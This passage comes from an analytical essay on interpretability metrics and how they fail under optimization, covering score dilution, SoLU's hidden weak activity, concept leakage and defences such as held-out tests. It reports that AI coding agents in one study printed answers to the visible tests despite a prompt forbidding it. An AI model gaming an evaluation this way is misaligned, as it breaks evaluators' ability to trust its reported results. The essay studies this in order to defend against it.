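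With the −0.060 exponent, even a 1% mismatch in loss corresponds to about 18% more compute. The choice of baseline probably matters more. The ordinary 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on only 3 billion tokens, about 2.3 per parameter, while a common rule of thumb is about 20. A smaller ordinary model trained on more text could probably have reached the same loss with less compute, so the penalty against the best ordinary model is likely higher than eightfold.

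Whether the extra compute improves interpretability again depends on the score. Compared with SAEs on the ordinary models, ParityTransformer's features did better on sparse probing and feature absorption but worse on explanation scores. Changing the model's answers on three tasks also took fewer edits with ParityTransformer's features. An evaluator who used only explanation scores would conclude that an ordinary model with SAEs is more interpretable and uses less compute.

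Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models, both to train and to run. Part of the extra compute comes from neurons that stop being active during training, and part from hardware that handles scattered nonzero weights inefficiently. Gao and colleagues see considerable room for improvement, but they doubt that weight-sparse models will ever approach the efficiency of dense ones.

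ParityTransformer's lower compute penalty doesn't make it the better choice, because the two methods produce different kinds of sparsity. ParityTransformer limits how many features are active but leaves the weights that process them dense, while weight-sparse training also removes most of the connections that a person would have to trace. Comparing how much interpretability each method gains for its extra compute would require scoring both designs with the same measure at the same loss.

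## What happens when models are optimized for the score

Even a measure that treats two designs fairly can stop working once developers aim for it. A score can rise without anyone understanding the model better in three ways:

- **Favourable settings:** the evaluator tries several ways of measuring and reports one that gives a high score.
- **Training on the metric:** the training process rewards the score, or something close to it, and keeps changes that raise it without making the model clearer.
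- **Hidden computation:** part of the model's work happens somewhere the metric doesn't inspect.

None of these requires intent from the model or dishonesty from the evaluator. The researcher who replicated the weight-sparse experiments switched to zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, and only later suspected that those circuits were less trustworthy.

Choosing a favourable setting can raise a score a lot. When van der Ben and colleagues scored the same Pythia SAE on four text sources, its average simulation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705.

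### Raising an average by dilution

Suppose a model's SAE has 1,000 latents with an average explanation score of 0.60. A developer replaces it with one that keeps those latents and adds 9,000 trivial ones, each of which responds to a single token and is easy to describe. If the new latents average 0.95, the overall mean is

(1,000 × 0.60 + 9,000 × 0.95) / 10,000 = 0.915.

All the new descriptions may be accurate, but the original 1,000 latents are no clearer. SAEBench's explanation score is vulnerable to this problem because, as Wang and colleagues describe, it is a plain average over randomly sampled latents, about nine in ten of which would be trivial.

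A developer could do this on purpose, or it could happen by accident when someone chooses a wider dictionary. SAE training could also cause it, just as rewarding the SAE for using few latents causes feature absorption.

### Printing the answers to the test

*Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) had AI coding agents optimize an interpretability score directly. The agents repeatedly rewrote programs that fit predictive models to tables of data. Each fitted model prints a text description of itself, and GPT-4o answers questions using only that text, such as what the model predicts for a given input. A model's score is the share of these tests it passes. The agents worked with 43 tests, and the researchers held back another 157.

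Some of the resulting models scored well on the 43 tests but much worse on the other 157. The researchers inspected these models and found that their descriptions often included printed answers to the 43 tests, although the agents' prompt prohibited this. Among the remaining models, the two scores had a correlation of 0.65, which slightly overstates the agreement because it leaves out the models whose scores fell most.

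Some of the successful models also print a simplified version of what they compute. HingeEBM prints a single slope for an input but predicts with a more detailed function. One HingeEBM model predicted nearly as well as the best existing method in the comparison and scored 0.71 on the held-out tests, compared with 0.17 for that method. The simplified printout can't be far wrong on the test data, because many of the tests check GPT-4o's answers against the model's real predictions. But the tests use artificial data, and the missing detail could matter more on real data.

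### The SoLU experiment

The best-known case of hidden computation in a language model designed for interpretability comes from Anthropic. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, wanted more neurons to respond to just one thing. They replaced the nonlinear function in each block of neurons with

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x),

where x is the list of inputs to the neurons. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, and gives much larger shares to larger numbers. If one of four neurons has an input of 4 and the others have 0, SoLU leaves the 4 almost unchanged. If all four have an input of 1, each falls to 0.25. This should encourage the model to give each feature its own neuron, since SoLU weakens any feature that is spread over many.

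SoLU alone made the models perform like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. Rescaling the neurons' activity with layer normalization after the SoLU step recovered the lost performance. The researchers then trained pairs of ordinary and SoLU models with the same settings, ranging from 1 to 64 layers (up to about 50 billion parameters). Each SoLU model's loss matched that of an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size, so any gain in interpretability would come with almost no loss of capability.

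To measure interpretability, some of the researchers rated 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model each neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron, usually looking at about 20 excerpts where it was strongly active. A neuron counted as interpretable if one rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest activity. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. With 64 layers, it rose only from 33% to 42%. The standard error of that 9-point increase is about 9 points, so the largest model may not have benefited.

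The researchers also rated a 16-layer model that had the extra normalization but not SoLU, bringing the total to 660 rated neurons. It scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models, so normalization may have produced part of the gain by itself.

#### What normalization let through

The raters saw each neuron's activity before the extra normalization, but the rest of the model receives it afterwards. Normalization cancels any scaling that applies equally to the whole list. Dividing by the softmax total is scaling of this kind, so

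LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x × eˣ),

where LN is layer normalization. The division therefore changes what the raters see without changing the model's output.

For example, one neuron in a four-neuron layer might have an input of 4 on two tokens. The other three neurons have inputs of 0, except that one of them also has an input of 4 on the second token. SoLU gives the first neuron an activity of about 3.8 on the first token and 2.0 on the second, while the version without the division gives it 218 on both. The model's output is the same in either version, but sorting excerpts by the neuron's activity ranks the first token higher with SoLU and produces a tie without the division.

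At least part of the gain is still real, because the exponential affects what the model learns. But Elhage and colleagues worried that features spread over many neurons could pass through SoLU as weak activity, which normalization would then scale back up. Such features could be essential to the model's performance but nearly invisible to the raters.

One of the researchers checked this on a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". They sorted about a thousand excerpts by whether they fitted that description. After normalization, far more of the excerpts with weak activity were unrelated to that description. The check was informal and the researcher knew which excerpts were which, but the result is what we would expect if the worry is right, as is the recovery in performance after normalization was added.

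Elhage and colleagues still considered SoLU an improvement, since it helped them understand many neurons in early layers, where they had made almost no progress. They later became more pessimistic about their rating method. A neuron can have one clear meaning when strongly active and several others when weakly active. They thought strong activity was an especially poor guide to a neuron's meaning once researchers start optimizing for that activity to be clean.

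The researchers chose a design that should make strong activity easier to interpret, but they trained the models to predict text as usual, not on the ratings. The models could still learn to use weak activity for everything else.

### Concept leakage

A concept bottleneck model first estimates the values of concepts that people have named, such as whether a bird has black wings, and then predicts a label, such as the species, from those values alone. The values are usually probabilities, and a probability can carry more information than the yes-or-no concept it stands for. Researchers call this concept leakage, and it can leave room for hidden computation.

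Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* with images of handwritten digits. They trained a network to estimate the probabilities of two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5", on images that included no 4s or 5s. They then froze that network and trained a second one to predict from the two probabilities whether each digit was odd or even. The correct value of both concepts was always "no", so the second network should have been 50% accurate, but it was 69% accurate.

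The two probabilities still varied from image to image, and they tracked the main way the images differed. That one dimension was enough to predict odd or even with 86% accuracy. The first network had never trained on the odd-or-even task, so the leak didn't depend on any reward for it.

#### Remedies for leakage

The digit experiment shows that training the concepts separately from the task isn't enough to prevent leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues also tried adding an unlabelled slot for a missing concept and making the concept values uncorrelated, but neither remedy worked. Uncorrelated values can still share information. For instance, a number that is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 is uncorrelated with its square, even though it determines the square.

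Rounding each probability to yes or no would remove the leak in the digit experiment, because every value would become "no". But rounding doesn't prevent leaks in general, since Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can carry a lot of information about the images. They suggest having experts help define and revise the concepts, and training models to minimize the information shared between concepts that should be independent.

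Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure how much more information the predicted concepts carry about the label than the true concepts do. They trace this leakage to causes such as an incomplete list of concepts and too little training on the concept labels, which developers can try to fix.

This measure can miss computation too. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied it to four designs, and one called ECBM scored only 0.0017, compared with 0.0523 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model. The paper attributes this low leakage score to ECBM predicting the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

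Some leakage may also be worth having. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) points out that real lists of concepts are usually incomplete, so a model limited to them can't be very accurate. The paper proposes letting the model use other information, but training it to predict the right label when it receives the true value of every concept. People can then still improve its predictions by correcting its concepts.

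With 22 bird concepts and 500 unlabelled values, a model trained in this way identified 73.3% of species correctly, compared with 47.6% for a model with almost no leakage. The two models detected the concepts about equally well. This is a good argument for using the leaky model, but it also shows that concept accuracy is a poor interpretability score, because the leaky model gets a large part of its performance from information outside the listed concepts.

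### What each defence catches

**Held-out tasks and metrics** are the best defence against training on the metric. The 157 held-out tests exposed the models that had printed answers. They can also reveal smaller amounts of overfitting. In *Pando* (2026), a coding agent spent about 25 hours improving an interpretability method on one kind of model, which made car-buying decisions. The final method beat the better of two baselines by 4.9 F1 points on that kind of model, but by 3.0 in other scenarios and 1.9 on models that gave unfaithful explanations. (F1 combines precision and recall.) The margins of error are about as large as the gains, so the smaller gains only suggest overfitting.

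New tasks don't help if the metric still measures the same part of the model. Elhage and colleagues could have rated thousands more neurons on new text without finding features hidden in weak activity. A metric that sampled activity at every level after normalization might have found them.

**Weighting features by their causal effect** counters dilution. If ablation shows that the original 1,000 latents in the example account for 80% of the total effect on the model's output, the weighted score is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.67 instead of 0.915. Weighting also reduces the incentive to train a model to have many trivial features. But the weights depend on the ablation method, which is another setting the evaluator has to choose. They also can't include computation outside the listed features, and a single weight per neuron wouldn't show when its strong and weak activity mean different things.

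Scoring a **null model** shows whether a high score requires any learning. A random network can have many single-token latents, so its score would show that much of the 0.915 requires no learning. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a similar check for leakage, which measures how well concepts known to be irrelevant predict the label.

For a fuzzing test, Chen proved that no rule based only on the marks can have a balanced accuracy above

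½ × (1 + d),

where d measures how different the marks are in active and inactive excerpts, from 0 (the same distribution) to 1 (no overlap). An evaluator can therefore check how much the marks give away before running a judge. Null models miss cases in which training has produced something real but incomplete. A SoLU model with clear strong activity could easily beat a random network and still hide many features.

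One way to **limit unexplained computation** is to train the explained part of a model on its own loss, as Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Standard Interpretable Model*. A second part then learns to correct the explained part's predictions without influencing its training. Switching off the second part leaves exactly the model that training the explained part alone would have produced, so an evaluator can measure the explained part's loss separately.

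Barbiero and colleagues conclude that the tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of model design, because the two parts together can match an ordinary model. But the second part can be as opaque as any other network, so for a tradeoff curve, the loss with that part switched off is a fairer measure of what the explained part can do.

Limiting the unexplained part of a prediction does not rule out leakage inside the explained part. The digit experiment had such leakage even though the whole prediction passed through two named concepts, which made the unexplained share zero. How well a limit holds also depends on how developers impose it. In controlled experiments, Barbiero and colleagues found that constraints added to the training loss held only approximately and only on data like the training data, while constraints built into the architecture held everywhere.

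**Independent evaluators** are most useful for preventing developers from picking favourable settings, provided that the evaluators choose the settings themselves and commit to them before seeing any scores. If they also keep the test items secret, developers can't train on them. Replacing only the judge helps much less. Singh and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with two other language models, and the new scores correlated with the originals at 0.83 and 0.85. That suggests the scores don't depend on anything peculiar to one judge, but another judge could read printed answers just as easily.

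Independent evaluators don't help detect hidden computation if they use the same metric. The SoLU raters didn't know which model they were rating, which protected the results from favouritism, but they looked only at strong activity and so could have missed computation in weaker activity.

### When training for interpretability is legitimate

Despite these problems, training for interpretability seems legitimate if the gain also appears on measures that nobody used to train the model or choose its design.

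Singh and colleagues provide fairly good evidence of such a gain. They gave ten of their optimized models as tools to four AI agents that analyse data, and compared the agents' work with analyses by human experts. The agents' average scores rose by between 8% and 73%. Pointing the agents to either of two existing software packages instead changed their scores by less than 4%. So the interpretability score measured something useful, even though some models had exploited it. But language models both read the descriptions and graded the analyses, so the result may not carry over to people.

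Steerling's training losses directly reward three of its four interpretability metrics. Madsen and colleagues did not include the fourth, known-concept alignment, in the losses, so its improvement with scale is better evidence of interpretability than improvement on the other three.

An extra measure of interpretability must be able to give a low score when the measure used in training is misleadingly high. If training rewards clear descriptions of strongly active neurons, a second judge reading the same excerpts adds little. A much better check would be to ask people to predict the model's behaviour on new inputs or find a fault planted in it, because hidden computation could make them fail.

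A held-out measure can also become less reliable if developers repeatedly choose whichever design scores best on it, even if they never train on it directly. An evaluator should therefore reserve at least one measure that plays no part in design decisions and use it for the published curve. If training raises the rewarded score by 0.20 and the reserved one by only 0.02, the curve should show the 0.02 gain.
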